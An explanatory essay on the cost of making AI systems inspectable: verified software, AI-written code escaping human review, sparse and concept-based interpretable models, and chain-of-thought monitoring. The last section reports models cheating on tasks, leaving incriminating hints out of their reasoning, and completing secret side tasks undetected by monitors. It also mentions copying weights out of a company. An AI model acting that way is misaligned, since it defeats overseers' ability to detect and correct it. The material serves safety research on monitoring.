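The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency accepts a standard called DO-178C as a way for manufacturers to show that the software is fit to fly. The standard requires more evidence when a failure would be worse. For software that could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Those tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. If testing turns up code that serves no requirement, the manufacturer must remove it or account for it. A rule like this would have caught the old code left in Knight Capital's software. The standard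 also requires someone other than the author to do much of the checking.

Aircraft makers have deadlines too, but a manufacturer that skips this work can't sell the plane. Its competitors face the same rule, so none of them gains by skipping it.

seL4 goes further, and no regulator demanded it. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, where a single bug can do any amount of damage. In the 2012 thread, asr had put some hope in operating-system kernels with mathematical proofs of correctness. seL4's developers had finished such a proof in 2009.

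*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team verified the kernel. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which they could translate automatically into the language of a proof-checking program, and then the kernel itself in C. They proved first that the prototype's design does only what the specification allows, and then that the C code does only what the design allows. People built the proofs by hand, and the proof checker verified every step. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the things a program might do, a proof like this covers all of them, as long as its assumptions hold. The team assumed, among other things, that the hardware works and that the handwritten assembly code is correct.

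They later proved that the machine code matches the meaning of the C source, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it. This protects against the attack described in Ken Thompson's lecture, at least for this kernel.

According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the first version had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. The team found 16 bugs in the C code through testing and student projects, and another 144 during the proof.

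| | Person-years | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | |
| Proving it correct, including 9 person-years on general tools | 20.5 | |
| Kernel and proof together | 22.7 | $362 |
| Estimate for a similar new kernel and its proof | 8 | $127 |

These figures come from Klein and colleagues. The whole kernel cost a little over $3 million, or $362 a line. Software certified to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluations, has weaker guarantees and costs about $1,000 a line, by an industry rule of thumb they quote. So seL4 was cheap for software of its kind. But writing the kernel took only about a tenth of the labour, and a company that just needed a working kernel could have stopped there. The Australian government largely paid for the rest through NICTA, a national research centre.

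The developers also gave up some speed. When a hardware device sends an interrupt, a signal that it needs attention, seL4 can take about ten times as long to respond as its design would allow, because proving faster code correct would take a lot of difficult work. The developers also had to keep the proof up to date as they changed the code. A small optimization that took a day to write took two or three more days to verify.

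### When models write the code

AI laboratories in 2026 have deadlines and no equivalent of the aviation rules for their internal code. They also use AI to write code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity.

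Anthropic says that good code has to work and be clear enough for another engineer to understand and build on. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is roughly as good today, though not all of them agree. Their employer sells the model, but they also have to work with the code.

Even clear code doesn't help an overseer much if nobody reads it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the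 company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed. By their stricter estimate, AI raised output by roughly 50 percent, and changes across the whole company accounted for the rest of the doubling. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the exact figure is uncertain.

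The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, about 11 of every 100 pull requests in the earlier period had no human review. There are now 310 pull requests for every 100 then, and about 99 of those 310 have no human review. The number of changes without human review rose about ninefold even though human reviewers were working harder than before. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number he or she approved without comment roughly doubled.

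Developers reversed changes no more often than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by a rush of bug fixes. But He and colleagues point out that these measures cover only a short period and miss maintenance problems. They would detect code that fails within a couple of weeks, but not working code that nobody understands. asr's argument about debugging has the same gap.

This was one customer-support software company that spent freely on AI tools, and an AI laboratory may review its most sensitive code more carefully. But Anthropic expects similar pressure, writing that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. A company that wants to go faster then has a reason to let more changes through without human review, because that is the easiest way to widen the bottleneck.

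Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds. A model's approval also doesn't help people understand the code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

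### Cheaper tests and cheaper proofs

Models can also do the tedious work, though. Developers skip tests, documentation and cleanup mainly because they take time. If a model can do them in minutes, the programmer with the Friday launch might have her single deletion routine before she ships. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so without Claude those errors would probably still be there.

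It is less certain whether companies will use the saved time this way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI use was associated with 2.1 times as many pull requests per developer for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. Maintenance, which included tests, documentation and cleanup, rose to 1.8 times its earlier level. Pull requests overall rose by the same factor, so maintenance did not take up a larger share of developers' work. He and colleagues sorted changes by their titles, which would miss tests bundled with a new feature. Still, the number of changes rose, and the company had set a target for that number but not for how many of the changes a person understood.

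Research on the quality of AI-written code is also divided. He et al. cite findings that AI-generated code added technical debt and weakened developers' understanding of their own programs. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than code written without it.

Companies may find a selfish reason to clean up their code. In the same study, adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but only by about 12 percent in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. If models work better in clean code, technical debt does more harm and companies have more reason to reduce it. However, the newer repositories also used more modern languages and tools, so the age and state of the code may not explain the difference.

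Proofs could benefit most from automation. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post about seL4, attributed the high cost of proof to labour, because people had written nearly all of the proof code by hand, at more than 20 lines for each line of C. It proposed generating proofs automatically. A model that wrote a proof would not have to be trustworthy, because the proof checker would reject any invalid step. An overseer would then have far less to read, since she could skip the code and the proof and study only the specification and the assumptions.

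A reviewer would have to study the proofs and tests closely. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification omits a delay before deletion, a program that deletes immediately can still have a flawless proof. Testing has a similar weakness when the same model writes both the code and the tests, because both may reflect the same misreading of the task.

The savings would also have to be enormous to cover a whole company's software. The company in the study has about 6.5 million lines of code. Proving all of it correct would cost more than $800 million at the $127 a line that Klein and colleagues estimated for a second kernel, if that price held for such a large and untidy system. A laboratory could more reasonably start with small pieces that protect the rest of the system, such as the code that decides which commands an agent may run.

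### The code around the weights

If a laboratory's training software were as clean as an aircraft's and its permission checks came with proofs, the model's weights would still be no easier to read. Even perfect documentation of the training software wouldn't show what the model had learned. A proof about the permission checks could establish that an agent can't delete live data without approval, but not that the agent will never look for a way to do it.

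Bad code around a model hurts inspection more than good code helps it, because investigators depend on that code for evidence. Sculley and colleagues give a typical example from a machine-learning team's settings, a note that one input "was incorrectly logged from 9/14 to 9/17". If an AI agent did something alarming on 15 September, an investigator would have to work from that faulty record. If three copies of a permission check disagree, she has to find all three to know what the agent was able to do. A mistake in the code that assigns rewards can even change what a model learns, as when developers accidentally grade reasoning text that they meant to leave ungraded.

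A laboratory that takes the time can fix problems like these with methods engineers have used for decades. But it may have to train a different model to get one whose inner workings people can read.

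## What a readable model costs

The transparency cost is the extra money, computing or time a developer must spend, or the capability it must give up, to build a model that people can read instead of an ordinary one. Researchers can measure it by training one model of each kind until they perform equally well, then comparing how much computing each took. They can also give both models the same amount of computing and compare how well they perform.

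These measurements can make the gap between the same two models look large or small, so critics and supporters of readable models would quote different ones. Suppose ten times as much computing lowers an ordinary model's loss by 10 percent, and a readable model needs 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. With equal computing, the readable model does only as well as an ordinary one trained with a hundredth as much, so its loss is about 23 percent higher (1 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 1.23).

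*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Suppose an ordinary model costs $10 million to train and one cent per answer. If prices rise in line with computing, an equally capable readable model would cost $1 billion to $10 billion to train and $1 to $10 per answer. A developer with only $10 million to spend on training would get a readable model about as capable as an ordinary one that costs $10,000 to $100,000 to train. The estimate comes from small models, so the multiple might be quite different for a training run this large.

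### Cutting most of the connections

Because a neuron with thousands of connections is hard to follow, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, which has the same effect as cutting those connections. They started with an ordinary, or dense, network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A network with so few connections has little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

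To check whether this made the models easier to read, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model, deleting as much of it as they could while keeping its loss on the task to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They replaced each deleted part's activity with its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the text. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task, and the researchers measured its size by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on Python code in general.

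Some of these circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. One, with nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

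Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it sits inside another list. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far. It treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. The researchers noticed that the average must fall as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. They predicted that the model would close a long enough nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. The researchers found the fault by reading the mechanism before they saw the model fail, which is close to the debugging that asr imagined in 2012.

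Each circuit they explained by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, and they had picked three that looked simple.

Gao and colleagues also measured how this readability affected capability. In a network of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. A larger network improves this tradeoff. For example, if two networks each have 10 million nonzero weights, training can find a better arrangement of them among a billion possible connections than among 100 million. In the experiments, the larger network had both lower loss and smaller circuits.

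A developer can therefore make a model readable without losing capability by using a bigger network, but so far only on a small scale. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Frontier models have thousands of times as many, and Leo Gao and colleagues think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match them. Gao does not regard the method mainly as a way to build readable models. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

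### Small circuits can be wrong

A circuit can be small and easy to read and still misrepresent how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsensical task in which the correct next word after an opening such as "when rita went to the woods" was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, even though the model had never learned the task. The pruning software had created the circuit by choosing which parts of the model to delete.

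Drori's other tests included sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Pruning used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. In such sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender of the second. The full model was also right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied on the first name. Pruning often returned a circuit that used the second name. An auditor who read that circuit would get a clear but wrong explanation of how the model chooses pronouns.

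Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also deleted nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The bracket circuit is better supported than most, because the full model failed in the way the circuit predicted. For the other circuits, the factor of 16 measures how much less there is to read, and someone still has to check that the circuits describe the model correctly.

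In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one weight at a time, without pruning. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They showed those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For example, one function returned "true" whenever the current word was "import" or "from".

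To test whether a function correctly predicted where the weight mattered, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function returned "true". Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight kept only in the "true" places, the function has recovered 90 percent of the weight's effect. They also tested keeping the weight only where the function returned "false". A loss of 2.009 would mean those places account for 10 percent of the effect. A function passed if the "true" places recovered at least 75 percent of the effect, the "false" places recovered at most 25 percent, and the function returned "true" for no more than half of the text. They repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text.

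| Model | Weights explained, same text | Weights explained, fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on varied text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

On the text that the functions came from, the dense model trained on stories looked about 60 percent as readable as the sparse one trained on the same stories, but on fresh text it looked only about 16 percent as readable. Sparse models are therefore much more readable than dense ones, but even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no explanation that held up.

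Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a zero weight needs no explanation, so most of the weights in a sparse model are explained. This is true but can make the model seem better understood than it is. If 990 of every 1,000 weights are zero, someone could claim to have explained more than 99 percent of the weights while understanding only one or two of the ten that do anything. On the other hand, the researchers' method probably misses some weights with a simple role, because its functions mostly depended on a word and its immediate neighbours and could not easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The functions also describe when a weight matters but not what it does there.

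### Rudin's three rules

All of this assumes that making a model readable involves a trade-off, which many people in the field take for granted. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, says that accuracy generally falls as explainability rises, with decision trees at the explainable end and deep neural networks at the accurate end. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary.

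Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm that searches for simple if-then patterns produced an equally accurate model with three rules based on age and criminal history. Fewer inputs also mean fewer data-entry errors. If a clerk gets 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has at least one error 73 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a form with three entries.

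Readability can even make a model more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s and free-text repair tickets. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The researchers gained much more by reading their models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and their most accurate models were simple ones. People usually demonstrate the trade-off between readability and accuracy by comparing models on a fixed dataset, which leaves out this benefit.

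Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and others, suggests this is because many problems have a large number of models with almost the same accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple. The survey also argues that interpretable models can handle even the hardest computer vision benchmarks.

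*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats readability as a restriction on which models a learning algorithm may choose, and shows that the restriction can reduce accuracy, improve it or make no difference. If the best model is complicated, the restriction excludes it, which reduces accuracy. If data are scarce, the restriction can help by excluding complicated models that fit the noise. Finding a readable model can also take more computing, even when that model is no less accurate.

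Language models differ from Rudin's examples. The columns in a court's table already mean something because people decided what to record, whereas a language model receives a string of tokens and has to learn which combinations indicate sarcasm or a missing bracket. Its task is also far broader than a yes-or-no prediction about one person. Rudin notes that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, which is enough to follow three rules, but Anthropic found 30 million features in a medium-sized language model.

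A weaker version of Rudin's claim may still hold, namely that for any language model there is a readable one that performs equally well. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports such a pair, though both models were tiny and wrote children's stories. Gao and colleagues had restricted the connections, but this team restricted how many neurons could be active at once. Each layer of a language model includes a large bank of neurons. In their model, each bank had 8,192, and for each token the software kept the eight most active and set the rest to zero. With so few active at a time, each neuron has to specialize. One responded to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

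To score readability, the researchers had an AI model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use only that description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 percent for blind guessing. To reach that loss, the sparse model needed banks of neurons eight times as large as the dense model's, which is a rough measure of the extra size transparency requires at equal performance.

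The cost also rose slowly as the restriction tightened. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed this formula, in which M is the relative size of the neuron banks and K is the number of neurons active at once:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the banks about 2.3 times as large brings it back down. That is much less than a factor of 100, but the formula comes from five-layer models and gives the increase in neurons, not in dollars. The software still has to calculate how active all 8,192 neurons are before it can pick eight. So far, readable language models can match ordinary ones at a small scale, but they are bigger.

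### Naming the concepts in advance

Rudin's simple models work because their inputs have names. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, tried to give a language model something similar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

The design builds on concept bottleneck models, which predict in two steps. A bird classifier, for example, might first estimate whether a picture shows a red breast or a hooked beak, and then name the species using only those estimates. Training penalizes mistakes in both steps, so the developer needs pictures labelled with these features as well as the species. No list of concepts for all of human writing existed, so Guide Labs made one. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into about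 33,000 concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text.

In Steerling-8B, a concept module sits between the main network and the last step, which scores the possible next words. Each word's score is a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "Canberra" is 6.0, with 3.5 from a concept for Australia, 1.5 from one for national governments, and 1.0 from everything else. These figures are invented, but in the real model the parts also add up exactly to the score. A developer could therefore know in advance that turning off the concept for Australia would lower the score to 2.5. With a sparse autoencoder, she would have to find the concept after training and then check that the model used it.

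This part of the model is readable, but the main network beneath it is still ordinary. The developer can see that the Australia concept contributed 3.5, but not how the layers below classified the text as being about Australia. The named concepts also cover only part of what the model has learned. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and 33,000 is about 0.003 percent of that. A hidden aim would most likely be among the unnamed concepts or in the remainder, since nobody would have put it on the list.

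The module makes up 4 percent of the model's weights, and its share would shrink in larger models. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Because both computing and performance differ, this comparison doesn't measure how much performance is lost to transparency or how much extra computing would make up for it. An ordinary model trained with as little computing as Steerling-8B might have matched the other models, or it might also have fallen 10 percent short, which would mean the concepts didn't reduce performance.

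Guide Labs' scaling experiments are better evidence. The company trained models with and without the concept module on matching training budgets, which ranged over a factor of about a thousand. The module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the budget. Larger models also scored better on the company's measures of readability, though most people would expect the opposite. However, Guide Labs was testing its own product on measures it had largely chosen, and the comparison leaves out the work of labelling a trillion tokens. The largest AI companies also train on far bigger budgets than any in the experiments.

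An earlier design shows why readability gained with little loss of performance deserves a second look. Barez and colleagues describe the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that a strong one suppresses the rest. More of the neurons then each represented a single concept, apparently with no loss of performance. But the suppressed neurons still carried a faint mixture of many concepts, and a later step that rescales the layer's activity could make that mixture strong again. Part of the mixing had moved to where the measure of readability didn't detect it.

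### Writing the model as plain code

In 2024, Gédéon and Segerie proposed having AI models write plainly coded systems. People could read such a system as they read other software, without having to interpret weights, though the model that wrote it could stay as opaque as today's models are. Developers could debug the system line by line, as asr assumed in 2012 that AI developers could. Nobody builds AI that way now, mainly because human programmers could never write enough code, and the proposal would remove that obstacle.

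Readable code may be unable to do what neural networks do. Programmers spent decades writing rules for recognizing objects and understanding sentences, and trained networks outperformed those rules. Perhaps people just lacked the patience to write millions of rules, and a machine could write them. But if these skills consist of weighing a huge number of faint clues, the code would need long tables of numbers, which would make it a neural network in another format.

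The study of individual weights is a small test of this, in which a language model tried to replace a weight's role with a few lines of Python. In the best case, it could do this reliably for 15 percent of the working weights, and the code covered only when each weight mattered. Stronger language models explained more weights, by up to about 30 percentage points, so the figure may rise. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also mention Tracr, a tool that translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer. It shows that a network can run a program that people understand, but someone has to know how to write the program first.

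People would also have to read the code. Suppose each of the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet took ten lines, for a total of 300 million. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 years of full-time work for one person. A company that spends billions on chips could hire 750 reviewers for a year, so the reading alone would not rule the project out. But each reviewer would see only 400,000 lines, and might miss a fault in how those lines interact with another reviewer's. A model could also hide harmful behavior in code that looks innocent, as entrants in the Underhanded C Contest do. And companies might skip the review, since software companies already merge many AI-written changes that nobody has read.

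Coding models have improved a great deal since 2024, and Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. But that code trains and surrounds models whose behaviour still comes from weights. It seems more realistic to move particular decisions into plain code. A bank could have a language model read a loan application and fill in a table of named facts, which a clerk could check against the documents. The bank would then decide on the loan by applying a short list of rules in Rudin's style. It could explain the decision using the table and the rules, and would need to trust the opaque model only to read the application correctly.

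### Which costs could fall

Much of the extra computing that weight-sparse models need comes from how AI chips are designed. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its circuits for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. When the few nonzero weights are scattered, the fast circuits spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. Software can skip the zeros, but only by using the slower part of the chip.

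Gao and colleagues think that some of this waste is avoidable. Their training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and it calculates updates for every possible connection although it keeps very few. Better software could reduce both problems. But they think some inefficiency is unavoidable, because even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to deliver each weight to the right place, and that wiring would take up room that an ordinary chip uses for arithmetic. Existing chips would run more efficiently if the nonzero weights were kept in blocks, or if whole groups of neurons were switched off together. Many large models already switch off groups of neurons to save computing, in a design called mixture of experts, but separating neurons into groups does not by itself make the groups readable.

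Superposition probably sets another limit, because it saves space. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed the neuron banks of their readable model into an ordinary dense form, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. A developer who wants to keep the concepts apart needs more neurons. Better methods might let her run only a few of them at a time, but she would still have to store the rest.

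Some of the complexity in ordinary models may serve no purpose, though, and a developer could remove it with little loss of performance. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained an existing language model a little further so that each attention head drew on only a few earlier words. The model performed nearly as well as before, and its circuits became easier to trace, which suggests many of the original connections between words were unnecessary. This method also avoids the expense of training a new model from scratch.

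The human attention needed to understand a model may be harder to reduce. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's 2025 forum post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be enormous, and expect people to need AI to help make sense of them. They also allow that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. If so, a developer could spend any amount on computing and still get a model that is too complicated to understand, even though it is accurate and fully laid out.

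A company might do better to make only part of its model's behaviour readable. Gao and colleagues trained a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second example worked less well, and both models had only four layers. But the researchers suggest using the same approach on a frontier model for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception. The company could then keep selling its ordinary model and pay only for a readable account of the behaviour that worries it most.

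## Written reasoning: an unplanned window and what clouds it

Developers of reasoning models got some transparency as a side effect of seeking better answers. The chain of thought that helped produce those answers turned out to be mostly in plain language, so an overseer can read it without a sparse autoencoder or a thousandfold increase in computing. But nobody designed the text for overseers, and developers could easily make it less informative without meaning to.

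### Why hard problems end up in words

A language model's layers run in a fixed order, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation. If a problem takes 300 steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the model can't solve it in a single pass.

The model can get further by writing. After 100 steps, it writes its intermediate result, say 47. The software adds "47" to the text, and on the next pass the model reads it in at the first layer and has another 100 layers to work with. Three passes are enough to finish the problem.

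Attention lets a model draw on the numbers it computed for earlier words, but it doesn't remove this limit. A result that first appears at layer 80 is available only to layers above 80, however many words follow. The model can get that result back to the first layer only by writing it out in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as the model's working memory.

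Models learn from human writing during pre-training, so they tend to use words as people do, although working memory doesn't have to be readable and a model could in principle give ordinary words a private meaning. According to Korbak and colleagues, today's models must write down some of their reasoning on hard enough tasks, and people can understand it by default.

The way developers give rewards also helps. Before reasoning models, people would ask a chatbot to "think step by step". The steps were part of its answer, and developers had trained its answers to look helpful and harmless. With a reasoning model, developers generally score only the final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to private thinking, which nobody punishes. A model that is about to cheat earns no extra reward for leaving its plan out of its reasoning. Korbak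 and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" first.

Developers have selfish reasons to read a model's written reasoning. If an agent fails a test because one of its tools is broken, the error message may appear in its reasoning, and an engineer can fix the tool instead of retraining the model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also uses automated monitors to catch models that exploit loopholes in their tasks. Both uses depend on the model writing down the relevant step.

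### What the text leaves out

Some missing steps are harmless. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, which any reader can fill in. They therefore distinguish monitorability from faithfulness. A fully faithful chain of thought would reflect everything that went into the answer, whereas a monitorable one only has to contain enough for an observer to predict what she wants to know, such as whether the model cheated.

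Other omissions matter more. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it has little confidence that any frontier model will describe its reasoning completely and accurately. It cites studies in which models left out important facts that reflected badly on them. For example, a model might take its answer from a hint and then write out a derivation that never mentions the hint.

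Anthropic makes a weaker claim that it considers better supported. If the text leaves out some information, the model probably isn't using the text to reason about it. The model must then process that information within its passes through the layers, which limits how elaborate a hidden plan can be.

Two tests bear on this claim. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning about mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which would have destroyed any code hidden in the exact wording, the model solved them just as well. Anthropic also found that its models do slightly better when they receive filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, so they can do some useful work while the visible text is meaningless. But the filler doesn't record the results of that work, so they can't return to the first layer. The model can therefore do many small calculations in parallel, but not a long sequence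 of them.

The limit is therefore a better safeguard against long schemes than against simple acts. A model that planned to secretly copy its own weights out of a company would presumably have to reason at length. But an agent can delete a database with one command and may not need to write anything first. In such cases the overseer depends on the model's tendency to write down its reasoning even when it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency "propensity", as opposed to "necessity", and don't consider it generally robust.

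A model might also try to keep something out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests that models are so far bad at this. Anthropic tested this ability by giving models a secret side task alongside their main one. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 3.8 percent of the runs where it reasoned at length, while earlier models did so in roughly 0 percent. That is still rare, but the test may be harder than real life in one respect, because the instructions for the side task were in the prompt and the model could easily mention them by accident.

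### The warning of July 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and described how developers might lose it. The paper came from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations.

Developers might make a model's written reasoning less informative simply by scaling up reinforcement learning. Pre-training ties a model to human language, but a reward for correct answers does not, and in earlier experiments such rewards made models drift away from legible English. Developers might also grade the reasoning itself, to make it shorter or more polite. Even if they grade only the answers, a model that learns to write agreeable answers may come to write agreeable reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. A new architecture could also let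 a model reason at length in its internal numbers, with less need for words. Recurrent depth, which OpenAI has reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra, is a step in that direction.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build good tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards, the documents that companies issue with new models. They also wanted developers to consider those results when deciding what to train and release. For instance, a company whose model became harder to monitor late in training might release an earlier version. A company that adopted an architecture without readable reasoning could explain its decision in the system card.

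They thought a developer might still reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so made a model much safer and its text only slightly less informative. They took no position on whether customers should see the reasoning. Customers who saw it could report problems, but the company would then be tempted to train the reasoning to look safe.

OpenAI has done much of what the paper recommended. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues promised that the company would report monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models, and OpenAI added results to the system cards of existing models, including o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guan and colleagues also released most of the tests for other developers to use. But the promise applies only as long as monitorability "remains an important layer" in OpenAI's safety strategy, and OpenAI decides whether it does.

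### Turning readability into a number

OpenAI's tests come from the December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments (the settings in which a model works). A monitor, usually another language model, reads what the tested model wrote and tries to predict something about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

The score, as Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, describe it, multiplies two rates. The true positive rate is the share of guilty cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. Suppose a model cheated in 100 runs and behaved well in another 100. The monitor flags 90 of the runs with cheating and clears 80 of the others:

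score = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Multiplying the rates penalizes a monitor that flags runs indiscriminately. One that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the rates would give it 0.5. One that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

A monitor that scores 0.72 can still raise many false alarms when misconduct is rare. If a model cheats in one run out of 1,000, 100,000 runs include 100 with cheating, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 20 percent of the 99,900 runs without cheating, or 19,980, so only about one alarm in 223 is real. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful if a false alarm is easy to deal with, for example by having the model try again. A company that wanted a person to investigate each alarm would need a much higher true negative rate.

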